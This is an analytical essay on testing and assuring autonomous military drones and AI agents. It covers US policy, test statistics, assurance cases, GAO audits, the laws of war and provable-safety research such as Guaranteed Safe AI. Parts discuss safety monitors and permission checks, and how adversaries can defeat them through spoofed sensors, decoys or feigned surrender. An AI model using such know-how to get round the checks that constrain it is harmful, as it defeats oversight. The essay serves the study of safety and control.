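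All weapons covered by the directive, including semi-autonomous ones, must go through realistic testing against "adaptive adversaries". They must complete an attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If they can't, they must stop or request the operator's input. Their design must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". A commander can exercise that judgement when deciding where and when to send the weapon, so a person need not approve every shot.

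Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first review and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Before fielding, they must verify, among other things, that:

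- tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy action;
- operators can understand it and switch its functions on and off;
- engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves;
- somebody will monitor it for changes in its surroundings, data or use;
- lawyers have completed a legal review.

Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including supervised systems, such as Phalanx, that defend a crewed ship or a base against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can waive the review for other weapons in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause does not cover the separate section on testing.

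The directive sets no maximum failure rate. It requires testing to provide "sufficient confidence" and designers to reduce the probability and consequences of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels". The glossary explains that this does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets. The directive also does not ban any type of weapon, as a Pentagon official pointed out when it was released, according to Breaking Defense.

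In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. No replacement appears to have become public by late October. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had no fixed revision cycle before. It also argues for treating the chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system. That change could bring planning agents under the directive. The present rules arguably don't cover them, because an agent that proposes targets to a person isn't itself a weapon.

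British policy covers far more projects than the American directive, which concentrates on three officials and a narrow class of weapons. The Ministry of Defence published the first part of JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. It applies to military AI in general, from logistics software to weapons, and requires teams to consider ethics, safety and legality throughout a system's life. Defence organisations appoint senior officers responsible for AI, and riskier projects need more senior approval. Under both policies, someone still has to judge whether the evidence is good enough.

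### How much a clean record shows

Suppose the drone flies towards the hospital zone $n$ times in trials and stays out every time. If its true probability of entering is $p$ on each approach, and the approaches are independent, the chance of such a clean record is

$$(1 - p)^n.$$

Testers usually ask how large $p$ could be before a clean record would become surprising. At 95 per cent confidence, they look for the $p$ that makes this chance 5 per cent:

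$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, which gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 test approaches without an intrusion, the testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the drone enters the zone on fewer than one approach in a hundred. If the army plans 1,000 missions near hospitals, the official who approves the drone has to accept that ten intrusions would be consistent with this evidence.

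To show a reliability of 0.999, or at most one failure in a thousand trials, testers need 2,995 trials without a failure, because the exact formula gives $\ln 0.05 / \ln 0.999 = 2{,}994.2$. If one trial fails, they need about 4,700 in total.

The same reasoning works for hours of operation. For a failure rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of running $t$ hours without a failure is $e^{-\lambda t}$. Showing that $\lambda$ is below one in a billion takes about three billion failure-free hours. A fleet of 1,000 drones flying day and night would need about 340 years to log that many.

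Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini examined such extreme targets in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). One of their points is that, without other knowledge, a system that has run for $t$ hours without failing has only about an even chance of surviving another $t$. To see why, treat every failure rate as equally plausible at the start. After $t$ clean hours, the probability density of $\lambda$ is $te^{-\lambda t}$, and the chance of surviving a further $s$ hours is

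$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda s}\, t e^{-\lambda t}\, d\lambda = \frac{t}{t+s},$$

which is one half when $s = t$. Engineers do usually have other knowledge, such as a record with similar systems, a careful development process or a partial proof. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that these help, but they saw no way to stretch them to claims of one failure in a billion hours.

A military drone doesn't need to be that reliable for an official to approve it. A more serious problem in war is that the formula assumes the trials resemble the missions. Suppose a certain pattern of jamming always sends the drone into the zone, but occurs by chance on only one flight in 10,000. A campaign of 2,995 random trials has only a 26 per cent chance of including it. An enemy who discovers the pattern can produce it on every flight, and nearly every flight will then enter the zone. The directive's requirement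 to test against adaptive adversaries therefore matters more than a large number of trials.

### Flight termination

A rocket or experimental aircraft may carry a flight termination system, which shuts down its engines or destroys it if it strays towards a town. Range-safety engineers have long worked with a reliability target of 0.999 for these systems. When the danger to the public is high, the US Federal Aviation Administration's launch rules require the onboard part of the system to have a design reliability of 0.999 at 95 per cent confidence.

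Engineers meet this target without testing 2,995 complete systems to destruction. They test components, analyse how they might fail, and use redundancy so that one failure doesn't disable the whole system. Suppose a system has two identical channels, either of which can destroy the rocket. If each fails with probability $q$ and the failures are independent, both fail with probability $q^2$. The system then meets the target if $q \le \sqrt{0.001} \approx 0.032$, which engineers can show with 94 failure-free trials of a channel.

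This saving depends on the two channels failing independently. If a bad batch of batteries disables both on one launch in 500, the system misses its reliability target however well each channel does alone. So even for a device that only has to receive a command and fire a charge, the official figure depends partly on an engineering argument that the failures are independent. The argument is fairly convincing here because the parts are simple, engineers understand how they wear out, and the design doesn't change between the tests and the launch. Two copies of the same neural network would give much less protection, since a disguised truck that fools one would fool the other.

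### Why software updates weaken old evidence

A clean trial is evidence about the version of the drone that was tested. Suppose the maker then retrains the route planner and is 99 per cent sure that nothing relevant has changed. That leaves a 1 per cent chance of a new fault. If the fault would send the drone into the zone on one approach in ten, it adds $0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.001$ to the probability of failure, which is the maximum allowed for a drone that must be 0.999 reliable.

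Thirty new trials would probably reveal this fault, because a drone that had it would pass them all only about 4 per cent of the time. But a drone with a fault that shows up once in 500 approaches would pass all thirty 94 per cent of the time. To rule out such faults without relying on old results, the maker would need to run thousands of trials after each update.

The directive deals with this by requiring more retesting for larger changes. Engineers must check that a change hasn't degraded critical safety features, using automated tools where feasible. New operating states need extra tests, and after a substantial change in algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures, the weapon may have to go back to the three senior officials. The directive also requires weapons to be quick to reprogram. That makes sense when an enemy changes tactics every week, but frequent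 reprogramming makes earlier trials less useful as evidence.

ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* describes a September 2026 Pentagon instruction that connects operational evaluation to the automated pipelines that build and deliver new software. Automated tests can rerun thousands of simulated approaches overnight, which helps if the simulator reproduces the conditions that matter. Keeping an independent monitor unchanged helps more, because the maker then only has to check that the new planner can't interfere with it.

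Another memo from that month, on weapons that shoot down drones, shows how officials may accept less evidence to get a faster decision. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders must count delay as a risk, and approvers must use other agencies' existing test results to speed up decisions. Approvers will also issue interim approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk. This approach is reasonable when enemy drones are already attacking a base. But a result from a desert range is weak evidence of how the same weapon will perform beside an airport, so somebody still has to compare the two operating envelopes.

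### Assurance cases

An assurance case links claims about a system to the evidence for them. Britain's Defence Standard 00-56 has long required a version for safety, called the safety case.

For the example drone, the main claim might be that it stays out of the hospital zone in winds of up to 10 m/s while carrying its munition. The maker could divide this into smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence |
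|---|---|
| The monitor computes the stopping distance correctly | A proof about its code |
| The drone brakes at 5 m/s² or better | Braking trials |
| The position error stays below 5 m | Flights with a separate tracking system |
| No command can bypass the monitor | Inspection and a red-team attack |

The argument has to show why these four claims are enough and why each piece of evidence applies to the drone that will fly. Suppose the maker ran the braking trials without the munition. The measurements are accurate and the claim is clear, but the loaded drone may brake at only 4 m/s² and end up inside the zone. A reviewer can spot that gap by reading the argument, but not by merely checking that braking trials took place.

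An assurance case is attractive mainly because it can combine a proof, a monitor and a test record, and it shows an official which assumption to question. It can also become paperwork that supports a decision people have already made. In September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded that a careful safety case would have found the danger, and that the people who produced this one had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe anyway.

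### The review of 240 testing practices

AI agents make an assurance case harder to write. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which is meant to use agents to scan intelligence and operational systems and offer options to commanders. It promised the program "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines whether existing methods could support such a promise. It reviews 240 documented testing practices, identifies eight assumptions behind them, and concludes that agents weaken all eight.

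| What established tests assume | How an agent weakens the assumption |
|---|---|
| Testers can divide up the possible behaviours and sample them | The agent works out its own steps towards a goal |
| Testers can specify the inputs | It chooses which sources to consult |
| Its connections to other systems stay fixed | It may gain tools or subordinate agents after certification |
| Repeated trials are comparable | Each output becomes the next input, so variations carry forward |
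| Old evidence stays current | Its memory changes without any declared update |
| Its objective stays the same | Its goals may shift under operational pressure |
| Results for the parts carry over to the whole | Outputs that are valid separately can conflict |
| A person can supervise it | Delegation between agents leaves less time to step in |

These problems undermine the $3/n$ formula. If the planning agent remembers earlier missions, its three-hundredth trial isn't a repeat of its first. Small error rates also compound over long chains of steps. If errors were independent, an agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time would complete 20 steps correctly only 82 per cent of the time. In practice they aren't independent, because a wrong answer at one step becomes the starting point for the next.

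Richard and colleagues found no support in the documented record for broad claims about how a whole agentic system will behave. They think four narrower kinds of claim can survive if the methods behind them mature. Applied to the planning agent, these might be:

- *A bounded mission.* The agent assigns only camera flights, in one valley, using three named sources of intelligence.
- *Correctness of the whole sequence.* Testers check the sources it consulted and the tools it called, as well as its final plan.
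- *Limits that software enforces during the mission.* The permission check blocks any flight into the hospital zone.
- *Measured variation.* Testers give the agent the same task many times and report how much its plans differ.

Some evidence can be gathered only once a system is in use, so Richard and colleagues want approval to be an ongoing decision rather than a one-time one. Evidence would expire under conditions set in advance, such as the agent gaining a new tool, and a named person would be responsible for any remaining uncertainty. This is a sensible extension of the directive's monitoring requirement, but it needs staff to keep monitoring the weapon after it enters service.

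The review is based on documents, supplemented by interviews, and its team ran no trials of military agents. Armed forces may have better methods that they keep secret. The review also names human supervision as an assumption under strain but leaves assessing it to later research. This is an important gap for the American directive, which relies on commanders and operators being able to exercise judgement.

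### Ten projects and a smaller test office

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, has examined how the Pentagon follows its own guidance. Its report *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, covers "Responsible AI", the department's programme for making AI safe and trustworthy. The auditors surveyed ten parts of the department and asked each about one AI project. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

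Every respondent had taken at least one step towards oversight of its project, and nine of the ten organisations had set up oversight bodies or started to. But four said their project's requirements did not align with the six Responsible AI tenets in a 2021 memo, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, which carries a report by NPR. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

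Six respondents had identified risks in operational use. A team that looks for risks should find some, so this isn't necessarily bad, and the four that had found none may deserve closer questioning. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an Air Force respondent complained that suppliers didn't disclose enough about the data and algorithms in their proprietary models. It is hard to write a good assurance case without that information.

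The survey ran from June to August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), and some projects were at an early stage. Officials had counted 378 AI projects by February 2026, and the GAO warned against generalising from the ten it surveyed. The survey covered procedures and did not test whether any machine kept to its limits.

The Pentagon division in charge of Responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan were incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The working council that coordinates the effort didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including guidance for generative AI.

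Directive 3000.09 requires the three senior officials to verify that an autonomous weapon's use of AI is consistent with that same 2022 plan, which the department has not finished carrying out.

The department agreed with the GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage. A GAO representative told NPR that the department had done neither by 22 October. The department's January 2026 strategy calls for AI models without usage restrictions that could limit lawful military applications. Such restrictions are an issue in its dispute with AI companies.

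The Pentagon has also reduced its independent oversight of weapons testing. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to end its contractor support and shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive, about half its previous size. In his memo, he called some of its work redundant. The military services still run most trials, but under the directive this office sets standards for realistic tests and judges whether the weapons it oversees have met them. It now has fewer people to notice when a service has made a trial too easy.

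Under a new arrangement, one task force is expected to handle the operational testing, training and deployment of autonomous systems, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. This may bring testers and users closer together. People who will use a drone have a strong reason to find its faults, but a task force under orders to field weapons quickly also has a reason to accept weak evidence.

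### Drone boats off California

Some failures in recent US Navy trials were obvious without statistical analysis. Reuters reported in August 2025 that an unmanned boat had stalled during a test off California the month before, and that another had run into its side, gone over its deck and crashed back into the water. A few weeks before that test, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the sea. Reuters attributed the incidents to software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from another supplier.

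Trials are meant to find such faults, and these trials did so before the boats met an enemy. The faults also support the warning by Richard and colleagues about combining parts, because a boat and an autonomy program can each pass their own tests and still fail together. An official who approved the combination based on separate test reports would have been relying on an unchecked argument that the two would work together.

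### AI Now's criticism and the Pentagon's position

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, argues that this standard is failing. Its main examples are Lavender and Gospel, Israeli systems that recommend targets in Gaza, but its argument is about armed forces in general. It sees no evidence that military AI meets basic principles of safety engineering or human rights law. It argues that developers choose their own thresholds, and that corporate secrecy and military classification keep independent experts from checking the results. It therefore supports a moratorium on military uses of AI until rigorous evidence provides sufficient assurance.

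AI Now favours specific claims about specific uses, with evidence for each, rather than mathematical certainty. This is close to an assurance case. Its complaint about secrecy is strong, since an outsider can't tell a thorough classified test programme from a poor one. For the same reason, a lack of public evidence doesn't show that an armed force has none. A moratorium on all military AI would stop low-risk uses, such as scheduling repairs, as well as systems that choose targets.

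The Pentagon publicly defends its approach in more general terms, pointing to the directive's testing and review requirements and presenting Responsible AI as a way to speed up adoption by building trust. Hegseth went further, arguing in a January 2026 speech that the national security risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Weighing those risks is a legitimate part of an official's job under this standard, but Hegseth can't know how large the risk from an unreliable weapon is without trials and independent testers to measure it.

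## Whether the rules that matter can be written down and modelled

A proof, a monitor or a permission check can enforce only rules that somebody has specified. For weapons, the most important rules come from the laws of war, which lawyers wrote for people who can assess a situation. Engineers who want to prove that a machine obeys such a rule may be unable to express it in terms of things a machine can measure. Even if they can, they may model the world too poorly for the proof to apply to it.

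### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. The rule on precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be disproportionate.

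A joint study by the Stockholm institute and the Red Cross, *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), traces these rules to a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. It argues that each rule requires a judgement about a particular situation.

Distinction is hard to model because a target's status can change while its appearance stays the same. A house that enemy soldiers use as a command post may be a military objective on Monday and a civilian object on Tuesday, after they leave, but it looks the same in a drone's video on both days.

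A programmer might try to write proportionality as

$$H \le k \times A,$$

where $H$ is the expected civilian harm, $A$ is the expected military advantage and $k$ is a conversion rate. Software can help to estimate $H$ from a blast model and a count of people nearby. But $A$ has no unit. Destroying a bridge might delay an enemy column by six hours, and the value of those hours depends on what both armies would do with them. Nobody has agreed on a value for $k$ either, and Boulanin and colleagues say that no fixed number can relate the two quantities.

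Precautions depend on what is feasible, which varies with the time and reconnaissance available and the danger to the attacker's own troops. The duty to call off an attack continues after launch, so a check at take-off can't satisfy it.

The law places these duties on the people who plan and carry out an attack, not on the weapon. A commander must therefore be able to foresee, with reasonable certainty, what the drone will do. How far ahead depends on when the attack legally begins, which lawyers dispute. Some say it begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. Boulanin and colleagues say it begins at activation, because anyone in the area who fits the target description is in danger from then on. On their view, a commander who sends a drone on a two-hour search must make a judgement that will hold for two hours.

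### Two rules and what a drone can observe

Suppose the army gives the armed version of the example drone two rules: "release nothing outside this area or after this time" and "do not attack a person who is surrendering".

The army first has to decide whether "outside this area" refers to the drone or to the place where the munition lands. If it chooses the landing place, the rule becomes

$$q \in A \quad \text{and} \quad t \le T,$$

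where $q$ is the landing point, $A$ the permitted area, $t$ the time of release and $T$ the deadline. The drone can't observe $q$ directly, but it can predict it. If its position fix is off by up to 5 m and the munition lands within 15 m of the predicted point, the prediction is wrong by at most 20 m.

A theorem in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a paper on when people are justified in relying on AI systems, shows how a safeguard should handle such errors. Let $R$ be the set of situations that might be the real one, and let $obs(w)$ be what the sensors report in situation $w$. A safeguard is sound if it never allows an unacceptable action. The most permissive sound safeguard allows an action after a sensor reading $o$ only if

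$$\text{the action is acceptable in every } w \in R \text{ with } obs(w) = o.$$

If the predicted landing point is 30 m inside the boundary, the munition lands inside the area in every situation that fits the reading, and the safeguard allows the release. If the point is 12 m inside, the munition might land outside, so the safeguard blocks the release. The army therefore cannot use a strip 20 m wide along the inside edge, which is about 4 per cent of an area 2 km square. If the clock may be wrong by a second, the drone also has to stop releasing munitions a second early.

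The surrender rule is much harder. The same protocol protects people who clearly express an intention to surrender, as long as they commit no hostile act and don't try to escape. Suppose the camera shows a man standing with both arms raised and nothing in his hands. He may be surrendering or signalling to his comrades. Another man lies still beside a wall. He may be hiding, badly wounded, or hoping to surrender but afraid to stand up. A sound safeguard has to block both attacks, because each picture fits at least one situation in which the attack is unlawful.

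| | Area and time | Surrender |
|---|---|---|
| What the rule depends on | Where the munition lands and when the drone releases it | What a person is expressing |
| What the drone observes | Position, speed, wind and time | Posture, movement and visible objects |
| Largest error | 20 m and 1 second | Unknown |
| Cost of refusing when in doubt | A narrow strip and one second | Nearly every attack on a person |

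An army that wants to attack people with the drone could loosen the safeguard by removing situations from $R$. For example, its engineers could assume that a man lying still is never trying to surrender. The safeguard would then be sound only under that assumption, and the engineers would have made the legal judgement without seeing the man, months before the drone encountered him.

The word "clearly" makes the rule somewhat easier for a machine to follow, because it doesn't have to guess at hidden intentions. The army could also announce a signal, such as standing in the open with both arms raised, and prove that the drone never attacks anyone whom its software recognises as giving it. That would probably save lives. But the law also protects people who have never heard of the signal and who drop their rifles, wave a shirt or shout at a drone that has no microphone. Boulanin and colleagues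 similarly argue that even if a weapon could recognise a white flag and hold fire, it would lack a person's ability to adapt to the circumstances.

A sharper camera would leave fewer doubtful cases, but it can't distinguish two situations in which people look and move exactly the same way. A soldier may also surrender after the drone has released its munition. If the munition takes six seconds to fall and can't steer, nobody can call off the attack in that time.

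### Limits on area, duration and target type

The usual substitute is to restrict the weapon so tightly that a commander can make the legal judgement in advance. Boulanin and colleagues recommend limits on target types, area, duration and the weapon's effects, along with human supervision and measures to keep civilians away, such as warnings and exclusion zones. Some experts at a 2019 workshop for their study thought better technology could one day meet the demands of the law, while others thought those demands would always require human judgement. Both groups accepted these kinds of controls as a minimum.

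These limits are useful partly because engineers can check many of them. The maker can prove that a monitor enforces an area limit and a deadline, given the usual assumptions about position and timing. Whether the limits protect civilians depends on facts about the area.

Suppose a commander confirms that a valley is free of civilians and launches the drone. If civilian vehicles enter at random, on average once every two hours, the chance that at least one has arrived after $t$ hours is

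$$1 - e^{-t/2}.$$

The estimated risk is 8 per cent after ten minutes and 63 per cent after two hours, so the shorter limit is clearly better. But the estimate depends on traffic figures that may come from an ordinary week, and traffic could be much heavier when people are fleeing a battle. A proof that the drone stopped after ten minutes would still be valid if the road were full of refugees, even though the risk would be higher than 8 per cent.

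Limits on target type also work better for some targets than others. Incoming missiles and warships are military by nature, so a commander can reasonably expect them to stay lawful targets during a short operation. A bridge or a pickup truck may be a military target only because of how someone is using it. Restricting the drone to tanks avoids many of these doubts, but it doesn't rule out attacking a tank whose crew is climbing out to surrender.

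Boulanin and colleagues say that such limits can support the judgements the law requires but can't replace them. They conclude that people need to supervise the weapon in all but the most static and predictable settings, but they also describe how badly people supervise. After American Patriot batteries shot at friendly aircraft in 2003, a commander called the crews' work "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A supervisor who trusts the drone because it has been right all week may not notice the civilian car.

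Even if the drone obeys its limits, that does not prove that it attacked only lawful targets, that the harm to civilians was not excessive, or that its supervisor would have stopped a bad attack. The division of labour is still sensible, because its limits mean the commander has to judge only one valley for ten minutes rather than every place the drone could reach.

### Machines that must prove they are safe

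Some AI researchers think proof could do far more than enforce a boundary. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want dangerous machines to be physically unable to act without a proof that the action meets a specification. They say military drones are among the devices that need this protection, and propose controllers that would prevent a drone from flying without a proof of safety.

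Their mechanism is a "provable contract", in which secure hardware checks a proof before it permits an action. As with proof assistants, people would have to trust only the specification and a small checker. An AI could therefore write the drone's software and search for the proof, however untrustworthy or intelligent the AI is. One such checker, for the mathematical language Metamath, has about 300 lines of code.

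Tegmark and Omohundro also argue for insisting on proof. A computer has a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, some sequence of events must violate it, and a sufficiently capable opponent may find that sequence. When all of a program's possible states are known, this is a good reason to prefer proof to testing. But wind, vehicles and people also affect what the drone does, and if the engineers leave one of these out of the model, the drone could break the rule even though the proof is valid.

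Tegmark and Omohundro suggest, among other applications, hardware with built-in rules about where it may operate and a trusted satellite-positioning module. This suits the area rule well, but false signals could still mislead the module. They list "provably valid sensors" as an open problem and suggest comparing several sensors so that an attacker can't succeed by deceiving just one. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to specify "don't harm humans", and recommend starting with goals that are easier to state, such as preventing anyone from accessing a computer without valid credentials.

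### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a more general framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the machine's actions affect its surroundings. A specification says which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a guarantee that the machine meets the specification in that model. The guarantee can be a proof that a violation never happens, an upper limit on its probability, or an estimate of that limit that becomes more accurate with more computation.

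The neural network proofs covered earlier mostly concern inputs and outputs. A world model lets a proof cover consequences, such as who is standing where the munition lands.

World models could range from a learned simulator that nobody understands to equations that engineers have formally connected to the laws of physics. People's behaviour is very hard to predict, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing everything a person might do and requiring the verifier to check every case. Suppose a munition takes six seconds to fall, can injure people up to 25 m away and may land up to 20 m off target. A bystander who runs at up to 6 m/s can cover 36 m in that time. If every bystander is at least $36 + 25 + 20 = 81$ m from the aim point at release, none will be hurt, whatever they do.

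That guarantee about human behaviour doesn't require predicting what anyone will choose. But it assumes that the camera has found every bystander and that all are on foot. A car travelling at 20 m/s would cover 120 m in six seconds. The method also doesn't help with surrender. If the model allows for everything the target might mean by his conduct, it must include the possibility that he is surrendering, so the verifier will never approve an attack on him.

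Dalrymple and colleagues also consider specifications in which a neural network supplies a concept that people can't define. An engineer could write "never release a munition at a person who is surrendering" in formal logic and use a network to classify who is surrendering. The verifier could prove that the drone holds fire whenever the network identifies a surrender, but not that the network identifies surrenders correctly.

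To the objection that the world is too complex to model, Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include uncertainty about itself. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a property that holds in the model for $n$ steps should hold in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

For a ten-minute flight with one step a second and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, this gives about 94 per cent. But $\varepsilon$ is hard to find. Earlier flights are a poor guide to its value in war because an enemy can choose the conditions, which is also why a clean test record is a poor guide.

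They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans would need a good model of the world, so an accurate enough model must be possible. This is less convincing, because an attacker's plan can succeed with an accurate picture of one route to its goal, whereas a safety proof has to cover every route. Their last reply, that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world and a world model at least makes them explicit, is stronger. For example, an official who approves the drone based on desert trials also assumes that the next battlefield will resemble the desert.

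### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since mid-2024. Its programme has a budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, and is due to end in late 2027. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, wanted to show that advanced AI could run physical systems, such as electricity grids, with mathematical guarantees of safety. The hope was that governments and companies would then agree to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks such guarantees.

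ARIA has since changed the programme. It had planned to give £18 million to one organisation to develop the necessary machine-learning methods, but stopped the competition shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple said in an interview (ARIA, 2025) that he would probably have chosen none of the teams, because he expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the methods anyway. The agency moved the money into software tools for modelling and proof. It also cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application.

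In May 2026 the programme's new director, Nora Ammann, published a plan, *Safeguarded AI*, that gives two reasons for the change. AI was improving faster than expected, and international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. Neither reason is evidence that the mathematics had failed.

ARIA's published results are modest. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, and built a library and mathematical models of the processes those people described. Other teams are building the proof tools, and a call for projects to verify or attack security-critical components closed on 1 July. As of late October 2026, ARIA does not appear to have published an example of an advanced AI controlling a physical machine under a guarantee of this kind. The programme has more than a year left, but its new focus makes it less likely to test the boldest claim, that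 proof can cover an AI's effects in the physical world.

Ammann expects AI to make proofs much easier to produce. She points out that people will then have to place most of their trust in the specifications and assumptions, so they will need to check those carefully. For the drone, easier proofs would help immediately with the area rule, but they wouldn't help anyone define surrender.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

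Critics of provable safety have long doubted that proofs can establish much about the world outside a computer, but one of their objections, that physics may change, is weak when applied to drones. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who suggested that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that existing theories are accurate in ordinary conditions, and no likely discovery about quantum gravity will change how far a drone travels while braking.

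A better objection is that knowing the fundamental laws doesn't give engineers a usable model. Chemistry, biology and much of engineering have no complete set of formal rules, and specialists fill the gaps with measurements and with approximations that suit one purpose. The drone's braking figure of 5 m/s², for example, was measured in trials rather than derived from fundamental laws. Even with a perfect theory, engineers would need to know the starting conditions, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge. They can use physics to predict where a munition will fall, but not to determine whether the woman on the road is a civilian.

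Supporters respond that engineers can design new systems to be easy to verify, instead of having to verify the world as it is. The seL4 kernel shows that this works for software, and engineers could extend the approach to locks, motors and sensors. But a drone's maker can apply it only to the drone, not to surroundings that nobody designs, such as the village below.

Critics also object that proving what a machine does is much easier than proving that it causes no harm elsewhere. A program may follow all its own rules and still send an ordinary request that triggers an unknown fault in another computer. A drone might destroy a lawful target inside its permitted area and cut off electricity to a hospital ten kilometres away. To rule out every such harm, engineers would need a model of everything connected to the target. Proportionality requires a commander to consider only the harm that is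 expected, which people can do without a complete model.

One suggestion in this debate is to speak of "provable safety modulo assumptions", meaning proof that a system is safe as long as the listed assumptions hold. This is a better description than "provably safe" because it is consistent with Fetzer's point about physical machines and encourages makers to publish their assumptions, as the seL4 team did. But a list is not enough, because in war some assumptions are much easier to break than others.

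### Assumptions that an opponent can break

Engineers of civilian machines can often treat their assumptions as failing by chance and estimate how often that will happen, but an enemy of a military system can look for the weakest assumption and deliberately make it false.

| Assumption | How an enemy could make it false | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| The proof follows the rules of logic | It can't, if the checker is sound | A small, independent checker |
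| The drone brakes at 5 m/s² | Damage it in flight | Braking trials and a wider margin |
| The chip runs the verified software | Tamper with it before delivery or after capture | Inspection and tamper-resistant hardware |
| The position error is below 5 m | Jam or fake satellite signals | Other sensors and a wider margin |
| A vehicle's appearance shows what it is | Use decoys, or move troops in civilian trucks | Narrower target types and human supervision |
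| No civilians are in the area | Move troops in among them | Shorter missions and human supervision |
| A person's conduct shows whether they are surrendering | Pretend to surrender | Human judgement, which can also be wrong |

The assumptions about logic and braking are fairly safe, since an enemy can't change the mathematics and has to reach the drone to damage it. The assumptions about vehicles and people are the weakest, because a tarpaulin or a pair of raised hands may be enough to break them. The principle of distinction also depends most on these assumptions.

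An enemy has different reasons to break different assumptions. If its soldiers learn that the drone never attacks anyone with raised arms, they can advance with raised arms. The laws of war forbid this as perfidy, but some soldiers may do it anyway. The army will then be under pressure to make the drone less cautious, which puts people who are really surrendering at greater risk. An enemy could also use false satellite signals to make the drone strike a hospital, so that the army is blamed.

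Ammann wants monitors to check during operation whether observations still fit the world model. Like the plausibility check on satellite signals, this could catch a sudden, impossible change but could miss an enemy who knows the model and feeds the drone observations that the model predicts. For example, a column of soldiers in civilian trucks, driving at normal speed on an ordinary road, would fit the model.

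## Whether a limit survives the move between civilian and military use

A survey company and an army that buy the same drone want different limits on it. Civil regulators, insurers and the manufacturer set most of the limits on the survey version, and they were guarding against careless pilots rather than planning for war. The army will probably keep some of these limits and remove others, and it will want a few reversed.

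| Limit on the survey drone | What the army would probably do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stay 300 m from the hospital | Keep it | The patients need the same protection |
| Save enough charge to land safely | Keep it, with exceptions | Losing a drone may be worth a few more minutes of video |
| Stay below 400 feet | Remove it | Soldiers with rifles can hit a drone at that height |
| Stay away from airports | Remove it | The airfield may be the target |
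| Land if the radio link fails | Reverse it | An enemy could jam the link and collect the drone |
| Broadcast the positions of drone and pilot | Reverse it | The enemy could find the pilot |

All six limits are in software, so a technician can change them without modifying the airframe. This also puts the limit that both customers want at risk. If the hospital is one entry in a file of civilian no-fly zones, a technician who deletes the file so that the aircraft can reach an airfield also removes the no-fly zone around the hospital.

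### DJI's no-fly zones

The Chinese company DJI, the world's largest drone maker, removed a limit of this kind from its products. In 2013 it introduced a geofence, software that compares a drone's satellite position with a map and keeps the drone out of certain zones. It added more zones after a drone crashed on the White House lawn in 2015. They included hospitals, according to Popular Science's *New DJI drone policy could fuel even more conspiracy theories*, so DJI's drones used to have a limit similar to the example drone's.

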